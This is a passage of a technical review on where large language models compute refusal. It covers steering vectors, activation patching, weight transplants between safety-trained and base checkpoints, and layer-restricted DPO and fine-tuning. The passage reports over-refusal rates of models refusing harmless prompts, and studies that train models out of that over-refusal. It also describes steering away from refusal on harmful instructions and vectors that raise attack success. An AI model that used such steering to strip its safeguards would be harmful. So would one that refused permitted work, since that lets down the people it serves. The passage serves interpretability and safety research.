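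## What steering at a layer shows

Steering adds a vector that may not match anything the model ever produces, whereas patching inserts activations from a real run. If adding a vector $v$ after layer $k$ makes a model refuse a harmless prompt, this is causal evidence that the layers after $k$ can turn the altered activations into refusal. It does not show that harmful prompts normally move the activations along $v$. It also does not show that layer $k$ computes refusal, because the residual stream would carry the vector onward even if layer $k$ wrote nothing of its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, likewise treats successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism, since a vector may change several features at once or work through unintended pathways.

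Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how a refusal vector affects later layers in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. When they let the vector act only through a selected 10% or so of the connections between components and held the rest at their unsteered values, they recovered 85% of the steering effect. Freezing the attention patterns, which determine the tokens each head reads from, weakened steering by 9% on average, while freezing the content that the heads read weakened it by 64%. The vector therefore acts mostly by changing what the heads pass on. Cheng and colleagues examined only the connections after the steering layer, because steering changes nothing before it. Their results describe how the model responds to the vector, and the refusal signal in an ordinary run may arise in some other way.

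### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that works perfectly may not be the one the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this claim. Let $h$ be the residual stream at the steering layer, $o(h)$ the resulting logits and $\alpha$ the strength of steering. For small $\alpha$:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

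The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of $h$. Its null space is the set of vectors $n$ for which $Jn = 0$. Adding such a vector to $v$ changes nothing in this approximation:

$$J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv$$

Any multiple of $n$ would also work, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$, and we cannot tell from the effect which of them the model uses.

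The original toy model gives an example in two dimensions. After layer 3, it refuses if $r + b$ is at least 1. If we take $r + b$ as the output and consider only these two slots, then $J = (1, 1)$, and the null space consists of all multiples of $(1, -1)$.

| Vector added to $(r, b)$ | Change in $r + b$ | Cosine with $(2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$ | 2 | 1 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 2 | 0.71 |
| $(0, 2)$ | 2 | 0 |
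| $(-1, 3)$ | 2 | −0.32 |

All four vectors make the model refuse a harmless prompt, but only $(2, 0)$ matches the effect of a harmful prompt on these slots in an ordinary run.

The proof assumes that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different values of the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. It also relies on the linear approximation and requires $J$ to have a null space. A language model has many more logits than coordinates in its residual stream, so there may be no vector with exactly zero effect on all the logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice many directions have almost no effect. The null space requirement is easier to meet for refusal, where we may care only about the refusal margin. Since the margin is one number, $J$ then has a single row, and in a model with 4,096 coordinates its null space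 has at least 4,095 dimensions.

However, $J$ depends on the prompt, so the proof's conclusion that the vectors are equivalent on all prompts holds only if $n$ is in the null space of $J$ for every prompt.

### How far other evidence narrows the choice

Suppose the toy model's Jacobian were $(1, 0)$ on a new prompt. The vector $(2, 0)$ would still raise the output by 2, but $(0, 2)$ would do nothing. Only the zero vector is in both null spaces, so these two prompts would identify $v$. Testing on held-out prompts can therefore rule out alternatives. If the researcher measures only the refusal margin, each prompt adds at most one constraint, so ruling out every alternative in a model with 4,096 coordinates would take at least 4,096 prompts. In the actual toy model, $J$ is $(1, 1)$ on every prompt, so testing more prompts would not rule out any further alternatives.

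Natural activations help in that case because, in ordinary runs, $r$ differs between harmful and harmless prompts and $b$ never does. This rules out $(0, 2)$ as a description of how the model normally refuses. But $a$ also differs between these prompts, so the difference in means after layer 3 is $(1, 2, 0)$ across $a$, $r$ and $b$, even though nothing after layer 3 reads $a$. A researcher would need to remove each part separately, or find prompts on which $a$ and $r$ do not vary together, to learn that $r$ causes refusal.

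Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their algebra. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, but did not test refusal. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference to how classifiers rated the text, but it did change the logits. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector did, whereas a vector in the null space would not move them at all.

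They point out that *replacing* the steering vector with a random one moved the logits even further. But this follows from Pythagoras' theorem whenever two vectors have unrelated effects. For formality in Llama, the steering vector moved the logits by 119 and the added vector by 64, so swapping one for the other should move them by about $\sqrt{119^2 + 64^2} = 135$. The measured distance was 137.

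They also estimated the size of the null space without computing $J$, using the directions in which activations hardly varied across 200 prompts. This estimate can be wrong because the output may still depend on such a direction. For example, the slot for $b$ never varies in ordinary runs, but the output depends fully on it.

For refusal, Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect. They trained vectors by two other methods at the same layer in Gemma and Llama. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections through which they acted overlapped by roughly 90%. The connections found for one vector also reproduced the effects of the others. The vectors were still related, because their most important coordinates overlapped more than chance would predict. But a researcher who knew only that each vector produced refusal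 could not have told which was closest to the model's own signal.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering produces. This is because prompts form a countable set, while activations can take a continuum of values. The result covers only exact matches and would hold even for a steering vector a millionth as long, so it does not show whether later layers process a steered state in an unusual way.

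Steering may work through pathways that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, or it can activate pathways that are otherwise dormant, as adding to $b$ does in the toy model.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but interventions could activate them and produce the expected answer through them. On a pronoun task, two common measures of distance from natural activations identified these cases worse than chance, scoring 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the hidden pathways were easier to detect by limiting later neurons to their range in natural runs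 with the same answer and measuring how much of the intervention's effect disappeared.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In one grammar test on unmodified Qwen 2.5 7B, about 30% did, but Liu and Chen had deliberately kept that intervention away from the directions that normally carry the answer. The problem may therefore be rare for vectors taken from natural differences and more common for vectors found by optimisation. Liu and Chen did not test refusal, but researchers could apply the same check to refusal vectors.

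### Dose and loss of ability

The error in the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of $\alpha$, so doubling $\alpha$ doubles the predicted effect but roughly quadruples the error. *RealControlBench* (2026) analyses how the approximation worsens as $\alpha$ grows and separates success on the target behaviour from performance on the original task. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of ability by assuming that later layers decode activations less well the further steering pushes them from their usual region. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead steers along a path fitted to natural activations.

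Strong steering can break a model's output in a way that looks like refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, steering a single attention head in a version of Llama 3.1 8B at strength 20 made the model write "I" repeatedly, which a keyword test may count as a refusal. The model also failed at strength 0, where it only repeated the question. Adding a zero vector should change nothing, so the code that applied the steering must have caused some of the damage.

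### Three training objectives, two sets of layers

*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, from September 2026, is the most direct comparison of geometry, patching and steering for refusal. It trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with three objectives: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO. Both kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 prompts built from the same safety dataset. The training data are therefore well matched between the two kinds of fine-tuning, but less well matched between either of them and ORPO.

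Each cell below lists the percentage of adversarial harmful prompts the model complied with, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts it refused.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5, 6.0 | 47.8, 59.6 | 45.3, 42.8 | 21.8, 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1, 0.4 | 44.2, 36.0 | 38.6, 0.8 | 3.4, 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2, 17.2 | 35.3, 62.4 | 36.6, 24.0 | 18.8, 32.0 |

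The study then measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer, relative to the average length of the activations there. In Llama and Qwen, this relative length peaked between layers 22 and 30 after plain fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually after fine-tuning with reasoning. Whole-state patching between harmful and harmless prompts gave a different profile, with the largest effects in late layers in all nine trained models. We would expect late peaks from this kind of patch regardless of where in the model refusal arises.

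Patching single components had different effects depending on the training objective. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after plain fine-tuning was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal (−0.33). After fine-tuning with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 promoted refusal most (0.90). In Gemma, many components had similar effects after plain fine-tuning and ORPO. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under all three objectives. But the study patched components only in the five layers with the largest whole-state effects, so it was unlikely to find important components earlier in the network.

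In four of the nine trained models, the study compared steering at the five layers with the longest refusal direction, which it calls recognition layers, and at the five where patching had the largest effect, which it calls execution layers. The table shows the results at strengths 0 and 20, along with accuracy on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model and training | Layers steered | Harmful compliance | MMLU accuracy |
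|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fine-tuning | longest direction | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| | largest patching effect | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, with reasoning | longest direction | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| | largest patching effect | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | longest direction | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| | largest patching effect | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
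| Qwen, ORPO | longest direction | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
| | largest patching effect | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

Steering works better at the layers where the direction is longest in three of the four models, though the study concludes that this is consistent. The exception is the ORPO version of Qwen, in which compliance fell by 8.8 percentage points at those layers and by 10.4 at the layers with the largest patching effect. The model also kept its general ability when steered at the layers with the largest patching effect.

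In the fine-tuned Qwen, steering where the direction was longest had already lowered compliance to 15.6% at strength 10, with MMLU accuracy still at 59.5%, so the loss of ability does not explain the advantage there. In the fine-tuned Gemma, though, the advantage is 20 prompts against 9, out of 250. All these results come from single runs, and the two runs of the ORPO version of Qwen differed by 7.5 points in accuracy before any steering.

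Layers chosen by geometry may have outperformed layers chosen by patching partly because the steering vectors added there were longer. The study uses the same symbol for the steering vector and for the refusal direction divided by the average activation length. If the code also steers with this scaled direction, layers chosen for a long direction receive a larger push. For example, if this relative length is 0.6 at one layer and 0.3 at another, strength 20 adds a vector of length 12 at the first and 6 at the second. Even pushes of equal length would put later layers at a disadvantage, because activations tend to grow with depth, which makes the same push proportionally smaller.

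In the fine-tuned Gemma, steering may also be weak at the patching layers because they are layers 37 to 41 in a network of 42, so few layers remain to act on the added vector. The comparison lacks control layers that have neither a long refusal direction nor a large patching effect. At most, it suggests that the length of the refusal direction is useful for choosing where to steer. It does not support other geometric measures, such as the SPINAL score, which the study did not test.

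We also do not know how specific the steering was, because the study does not report how often the models refused harmless prompts when steered towards refusal. Steering Llama at strength 10 cut its MMLU accuracy from 35.5% to 0% in the version trained with plain fine-tuning, from 31.5% to 4% in the version fine-tuned with reasoning, and from 28.5% to 0% in the version trained with ORPO. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

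### Clear separation with little control

Steering a layer can also have little effect even when the layer clearly separates harmful from harmless inputs. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, found this in the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes images before the language layers. They scaled each activation's component along the difference between mean activations on unsafe and safe images. A strength of 4 multiplies this component by five, and a strength of −4 reverses it and triples its size. The table shows the percentages of unsafe and safe inputs that the model rejected when all image tokens were steered.

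| Strength | Layers 7–10: unsafe, safe | Layers 18–20: unsafe, safe |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 96, 88 | 84, 20 |
| 0 | 84, 32 | 84, 32 |
| 1 | 94, 60 | 82, 32 |
| 2 | 70, 44 | 84, 38 |
| 4 | 6, 8 | 80, 66 |

At layer 20, the two kinds of image were clearly separated along the direction, but steering layers 18 to 20 left the rejection of unsafe inputs at 80% to 84%. A shortage of later layers cannot explain this, since the whole language model comes after them. However, steering these deeper layers at the highest strength doubled rejections of safe inputs.

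Steering layers 7 to 10 had large effects but did not give precise control. The model rejected nearly everything at one extreme and almost nothing at the other, and the effect switched from more rejection to less between strengths 1 and 4. That switch should not have happened if the vector simply carried a signal for "unsafe". Strong steering may have made the images hard for the language model to interpret. Multiplying all activations in the deeper layers 18 to 22 by 1.15 also affected refusal, raising rejection of unsafe inputs from 72% to 96% and of safe inputs from 26% to 91%.

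*Lagged Coupling* (2026) finds a similar gap during training, where a probe can read a representation before steering along the probe's direction has any effect. The experiments added a simple vector at a single site, so more elaborate interventions might have worked earlier in training.

### When steering is unreliable

Separability does sometimes predict successful steering. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis posted in 2026, tested 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when a behaviour's positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction, and when the activation differences for its training examples pointed the same way. This does not contradict Karamat and colleagues, who compared different depths for one behaviour, whereas Braun compared different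 behaviours.

Even when steering works on average, it can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some prompts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) identifies four types of failure. In the most common type, the prompt's activation already points away from the steering direction. In another, which affected 10% to 27% of cases, activations were so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had almost no consistent effect. A null result at one layer therefore does not show that the layer is irrelevant to refusal, because the site may be unstable or the vector poorly estimated.

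Steering can also act through the text a model writes. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested models that reason in writing before they answer, using 100 harmful instructions that the models normally refused. Steering away from refusal was less effective when the researchers kept the original reasoning fixed than when they let the model rewrite it under steering. Reasoning written under steering still influenced the answer after the steering stopped. In such models, a vector affects the final answer both directly, through later layers, and indirectly, through the reasoning.

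### Reliable control as evidence

Defenders of steering can reply that this standard is too strict. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) argues that changing a causal feature should change behaviour predictably, which makes steering an important test of a proposed mechanism. A random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely produces refusal. If a vector computed from ordinary prompts produces refusal on new prompts, in proportion to the steering strength and with little other effect, the result is unlikely to be a coincidence.

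Results from Khindkar and Povarova support this reply. They steered Gemma 2 9B on ordinary prompts with features from the two components of its refusal direction. The harmful-content features produced safety warnings, while the self-reference features produced evasive remarks about the model itself. General damage to the model would not produce such different answers to the same prompts.

The reply is convincing about directions, because three findings together are good evidence that they play a causal role. Harmful prompts naturally move the model's activations along the vector, later layers respond to steering with it, and refusal depends on the direction, as Arditi and colleagues showed by removing it. Each vector still needs to be checked for specificity, because *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for other behaviours partly overlap with the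 refusal direction and so change how often attacks on a model succeed.

The reply does not extend to the layer where researchers add the vector. In the toy model, adding 2 to $r$ after layer 1, 2 or 3 always makes the model refuse a harmless prompt, even though only layer 2 writes to $r$.

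## Is refusal computed where training changed the model?

Patching and steering change a model's activations but not its weights, so they cannot show which of the weight changes made by safety training produce refusal. To find out, researchers have to build a version of the model in which safety training has changed only some layers.

There are two ways to build it. Let $\theta^0$ be the weights before safety training, $\theta^1$ the weights after it, and $S$ a set of layers. A weight transplant combines the two checkpoints:

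$$\theta^{S}_l = \begin{cases}\theta^1_l & \text{if } l \in S\\ \theta^0_l & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Layer-restricted training instead goes back to $\theta^0$ and minimises the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ again with the other layers frozen:

$$\tilde\theta^{S} = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to } \theta_l = \theta^0_l \text{ for } l \notin S$$

A transplant tests the changes that ordinary training made to the layers in $S$, while restricted training tests what those layers can learn when the rest are held fixed. Only restricted training produces the model that would have existed if training had been limited to $S$, because the layers in $S$ would have changed differently if the others had not changed too.

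Patching can give a different result from transplanting, because it copies only what a layer did on one prompt. A transplant copies how the layer responds to any input, including inputs it never received in the trained model. In the toy model, transplanting the backup in layer 3 into the earlier checkpoint produced refusal. Patching in layer 3's output from the safety-trained checkpoint on a harmful prompt would do nothing, because the backup writes zero while layer 2 works.

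A transplant can also miss a layer that refusal depends on. Suppose training made layer 1 write a harm signal into a new slot and made layer 2 read it. Copying either layer alone would not produce refusal, but copying both would.

### What transplants transfer

For their largest test, Zong and colleagues selected 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained model, RealSafe-R1-7B, refused and its counterpart answered. They copied various weights into the counterpart and counted its refusals. They number layers from 0.

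| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All MLPs | 61 | 33 |
| All attention parts | 8 | 2 |
| First, middle or last five layers | 8 each | 0 each |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLPs of layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

The MLPs clearly transferred more refusal than the attention parts on all three sets of 30 harmful prompts, and again in a second pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B and the safety-trained saferlhf_ultra_sft. However, the MLPs contain about seven times as many weights as the attention parts in the RealSafe architecture, and about four times as many in the Llama one. Zong and colleagues did not compare equal numbers of MLP and attention weights.

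They conclude that safety alignment is "localized" and single out layers 8 to 11. The evidence for this is much weaker. The best four-layer block of MLPs transferred 13 refusals, the next best (layers 20 to 23) transferred 11, and the other five transferred 4 to 8. A difference of two prompts doesn't show that one block matters more than another. If all seven blocks had the same true rate of 8%, the best would still transfer at least 13 refusals about one time in three.

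Consistency across tests is a better argument. Zong and colleagues ran six greedy searches, one for each pair of models and each set of 30 prompts, adding the most helpful block at each step. The block of layers 8 to 11 came first every time. Six random choices would almost never agree, so the result is some evidence, although three of the searches tested the same model weights. But this block never led by more than one prompt. In two searches it tied with other blocks, and the number of safe answers that weren't refusals broke the tie. In one of those two, no block had transferred any refusals.

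The two pairs also differed in which half of the network transferred more refusals. In the RealSafe pair, it was the second half, even though layers 8 to 11 are in the first. In the Llama pair, the first half transferred 18 of 30 refusals on one benchmark and the second half transferred none.

### Blocks that work only together

In the RealSafe pair, the two halves transferred 24 and 44 refusals, so together they account for at most 68 of the 100 prompts. The other 32 or more seem to need changes from both halves. The effect is stronger in the Llama pair, where "localized" describes the result poorly. On one benchmark, the eight MLP blocks transferred 3 refusals in total when copied one at a time, but 21 when copied together. The last block added in that search, layers 20 to 23, raised the count from 12 to 21, although it had transferred none by itself.

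Refusal counts can exaggerate these interactions, though. Suppose a model refuses once some total reaches 1, and each of two transplanted layers adds 0.6. Only transplanting both produces refusal, even though their contributions just add up. Measuring the refusal margin would distinguish this case from layers whose effects depend on one another.

Adding a block sometimes lowered refusal. In the 100-prompt test, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. Five of the six smaller searches also included a drop, the largest from 24 to 19 out of 30. Zong and colleagues take this as evidence that blocks interact, which is plausible, but some of the drops may be noise. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. A greedy search also favours lucky results because it keeps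 the highest count at each step, except the last, where only one block is left to add.

Sampling also affects the baseline. The filter kept prompts that the unmodified counterpart had answered once, but the counterpart might refuse some of them on a second attempt. Zong and colleagues do not report such a rerun. Four very different transplants in the RealSafe pair each produced 8 refusals, so the counterpart may have refused some of these prompts anyway. This is less of a concern in the Llama pair, where many transplants produced no refusals.

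The filter also makes the hybrids look worse on harmless prompts than they are. The hybrid with all of RealSafe's MLPs refused 33 of the 100 harmless prompts, but it was more selective on them than RealSafe, which had refused all 100.

Neither pair tests preference training, because RealSafe-R1-7B learned from example answers and so, judging by its name, did saferlhf_ultra_sft. The Llama comparison also may not isolate safety training. The safety-trained model started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so if its counterpart is the plain base model, the transplanted weights also include the effects of general instruction training.

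Zong and colleagues copied weights only into the less safe model, which tests whether those weights are sufficient but not whether they are necessary. They acknowledge that their results concern where safety information is stored, not how the model computes refusal.

### Training one block at a time

Researchers have studied restricted training more carefully for DPO than for refusal. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025, revised 2026), Chen, Dong and Zhang trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to each chosen weight matrix. The rank of that product limits how many directions the change can have. They adapted only attention weights, so their results do not cover the MLPs, which mattered most in the transplants.

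Training fewer layers usually also means training fewer weights, which confounds many comparisons of layers. Their main control for this compared, in Qwen, rank-16 additions in nine middle layers with additions of rank 5 or 6 in all 28 layers, so that both versions had exactly 3.244 million trainable weights. The version confined to the middle layers reached a lower DPO loss on held-out pairs, and the same was true for Llama.

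They also trained windows of nine or eleven layers at eight different depths, with three random seeds each. Before training, the DPO loss is exactly $\ln 2$, about 0.693, because the model and its frozen copy are identical. Training all layers at rank 16 lowered it to 0.674 in Qwen and 0.655 in Llama. The best window achieved 94% of this reduction in Qwen (layers 13 to 21) and 97% in Llama (layers 6 to 16), while training about a third as many weights.

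In another experiment, they trained additions in all layers and then kept only those in one third of the network. This amounts to a weight transplant, so we can compare the two methods on the same models. The table shows what share of the all-layer reduction in loss each method achieved.

| Part of the network | Qwen: kept after full training | Qwen: trained alone | Llama: kept after full training | Llama: trained alone |
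|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16% | 7% | 50% | 60% |
| Middle | 77% | 85% | 65% | 79% |
| Late | 29% | 41% | 13% | 30% |

Both methods rank the three parts in the same order within each model, although the layers trained alone differ from the thirds by one layer in two cases and the figures for kept additions come from a single training run. In five of six cases, layers did better when trained alone than when only their additions from full training were kept, so a transplant can underestimate what a layer can learn. The late layers did poorly by both methods, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO has to act near the output.

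Lower loss did not reliably mean better answers. In Llama, training only the middle third of the layers gave a lower loss than spreading the same number of weights over all layers, but two language-model judges preferred the spread version, by 7.6 and 8.3 percentage points. In Qwen, one judge preferred the middle version by 8.1 points and the other showed no clear preference. Removing the additions in Llama's early third after full training lowered judged quality by 0.46 on a five-point scale, while removing those in the middle third made no clear difference to quality, even though they mattered more for the loss.

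These gains were small. Qwen trained on all layers ranked only 59% of the held-out pairs correctly. Chen, Dong and Zhang also do not report safety separately from overall quality, so we cannot tell which layers learned to refuse.

### Relaxing refusal in different layers

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested refusal more directly in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They trained chat models to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous while still refusing harmful ones, using supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples and additional steps to keep the two kinds of request apart. In Llama 2 7B Chat, they compared blocks of 10 or 11 layers. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests answered on two over-refusal benchmarks, the percentage of safe responses on a set of harmful requests, and accuracy on MMLU.

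| Layers trained | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest | Safe responses | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 76.0 | 96 | 46.8 |
| 1–11 | 61.9 | 90.0 | 96 | 46.6 |
| 12–22 | 77.0 | 97.0 | 96 | 46.8 |
| 14–24 | 62.4 | 85.3 | not reported | not reported |
| 23–32 | 56.0 | 81.3 | 97 | 46.8 |
| All | 77.0 | 97.3 | 97 | 46.8 |

Training only the middle block worked as well as training the whole network, and training only the late block worked worst. Chen, Hao and colleagues had chosen the middle block, layers 12 to 22, in advance because harmful and ordinary prompts became geometrically separable fastest there. In this case, a correlational measure identified a good place to train.

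The experiment shows which layers could learn to make exceptions to refusal, but not where the model learned to refuse. The model already responded safely to 96% of the harmful requests, so no block could improve safety much.

The result for layers 14 to 24 is also puzzling. This block shares nine of its eleven layers with the best one, but it did barely better than the early block on one benchmark and worse on the other. Layers 12 and 13 might be essential, although training layer 13 alone raised the OKTest score only to 78.7%. The result could also reflect large variation between training runs, since the standard setup used a single random seed. Training each block with several seeds would show which explanation is right.

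The same study suggests why wanted and unwanted refusals tend to arrive together, as they did in Zong and colleagues' transplants. Take a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous. Let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ be the gradient of the loss for teaching the model to refuse it, $g_{\text{help}}$ the gradient for teaching the model to answer it, and $\bar g$ the average gradient on harmful examples. One small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes the log-probability of refusing this prompt, relative to answering it, by approximately:

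$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\ \bar g\rangle$$

If training on harmful examples moves the weights more toward refusing the harmless prompt than toward answering it, this quantity is positive and over-refusal grows. In three models, a slightly stricter condition held for 70% to 84% of such prompts. The overlap is in the directions of the weight changes, so choosing different layers would not necessarily remove it.

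### How DPO spreads its changes

Das and colleagues reported that more than half of the DPO gradient fell on the last ten layers. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) suggests a more even distribution. Erdogan measured how far each layer's weights moved when Llama 3.2 1B learned to give more helpful answers. Standard DPO spread its changes more evenly across the layers than a variant that trains a linear approximation of the model. The variant concentrated its changes in deeper layers.

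This is only a comparison between two methods, on one small model and without refusal data, so it does not show that DPO changes all layers equally. It also measures weight changes, whereas Das and colleagues measured gradients. The two can differ greatly because of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Erdogan used a form of Adam, which changes each weight by roughly:

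$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If one layer's gradients are ten times as large as another's, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both ten times as large, so the weights in both layers move about equally far. Gradients could therefore be concentrated in late layers while the resulting changes are spread throughout the network.

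Chen, Dong and Zhang's evidence conflicts with SPINAL more directly, because it concerns gradients. In Qwen, gradients were largest in layers 14 to 17 of 28. In Llama, they were high in the early and middle layers and dropped after layer 21. However, these exploratory measurements come from an earlier version of their code, cover only the additions to attention weights, and were taken after 95 training steps, whereas Das and colleagues measured gradients during the last pass through the data. Where gradients are largest may depend on which weights are trainable and how far training has progressed.

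Even a change to very few weights need not be confined to a few layers. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why DPO might leave most weights almost unchanged. Each training pair $i$ pushes the weights along the difference between the gradients for its preferred answer $y_i^+$ and its rejected answer $y_i^-$:

$$\Phi_i = \beta\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid p_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid p_i)\right)$$

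Where the two answers share words, especially at the beginning, their gradients largely cancel. In models with 124 million to 9 billion weights, more than 90% of the entries in $\Phi_i$ were close to zero. Under a linear approximation, the total change is a weighted sum of the vectors $\Phi_i$.

The sparsity result does not show whether the remaining entries all lie in one layer or are scattered over every layer. A refusal and a compliant answer also often differ from the first word, so less may cancel in safety training. Adam can also turn a small but steady gradient into a sizeable change.

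### The largest part of a change

Researchers can divide a weight update by direction as well as by layer. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) took the change that preference training made to each weight matrix and ordered its directions by size. For LoRA updates of rank 64, they called the 16 largest directions the head and the rest the tail. Every adapted matrix has its own head, so the head spans all the adapted layers.

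Researchers used DPO to train two models on tasks whose answers a program can check, one on short, direct tasks and the other on tasks that need several steps. Adding only the head to the original model reproduced most of the visible change in behaviour, while adding only the tail did almost nothing. When they combined the head from one model with the tail from the other, the result behaved much like the model that supplied the head.

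The result changed when they applied the restriction during training, removing everything except the 16 largest directions after every step. The model learned something, but it performed far worse than with ordinary training, particularly on tasks unlike the training examples. Training only the tail also achieved little. In the multi-step model, the head extracted *after* full training had done better on unfamiliar tasks than the complete update, so the head could clearly support that behaviour, but training with only the head did not reach the same solution.

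This could happen even if the tail contains no knowledge that the head lacks, because a direction that becomes important late in training has to start small, and removing small directions after every step could prevent it from growing. Either way, training restricted to the part of an update that is enough to produce a behaviour can fail to teach that behaviour. Similarly, even if transplanting a few layers produced refusal, training only those layers might not. The experiment did not involve refusal, so this remains a possibility to test.

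### From facts to refusal

Research on facts first made clear that the place where a model uses information can differ from the place where an edit works best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of patching. They added noise to the subject of the sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original MLP activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

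Separately, they edited the weights of one MLP to make the model give a false answer instead. They used ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues developed alongside their patching study. They measured the edit's success as $(p^* - p)/(1 - p)$, where $p$ and $p^*$ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit.

Tracing a fact to a layer barely helped predict whether editing that layer would succeed, though we would expect edits to work best where tracing locates the fact. At layer 6, where these edits are usually made, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

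These percentages are hard to interpret because edit success averaged more than 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the apparent importance of the choice of layer probably comes from the poor results at the last one. The high success rates do support Hase and colleagues' main point. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the model stored the fact there.

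They tried four other editing tasks. Tracing results were related to editing success in the task designed to be most like tracing, where the edit had to restore the correct answer despite a noisy subject. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

There is good reason to expect a similar gap for refusal. Many layers can write to the refusal direction, so training could create the signal at a different depth from where the model normally produces it. Eswar and colleagues were able to make the same model refuse by editing it at different depths. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, too, the layers with the largest patching effects were usually not the best ones to steer, although those patches were bound to favour late layers.

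Location could also matter more for refusal than for a single fact. ROME has to change the answer to one question and its paraphrases, and it can do this by editing almost any layer. Safety training has to teach a model to refuse many kinds of harmful requests and still answer harmless ones that look similar. Late layers may be unable to learn this distinction if the information they need has faded by then. Results from Chen, Hao and colleagues fit this explanation. In Llama 2 7B Chat, harmful prompts and harmless but dangerous-sounding ones were easy to tell apart at layer 13 and overlapped more in deeper layers, and training only the late layers worked worst.

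## What a convincing test of a layer claim would report

Suppose the claim is that the last ten layers mediate the refusal that DPO added to a model. DPO changes the weights of those layers, and it also changes their inputs by changing earlier layers. A test has to separate these two effects.

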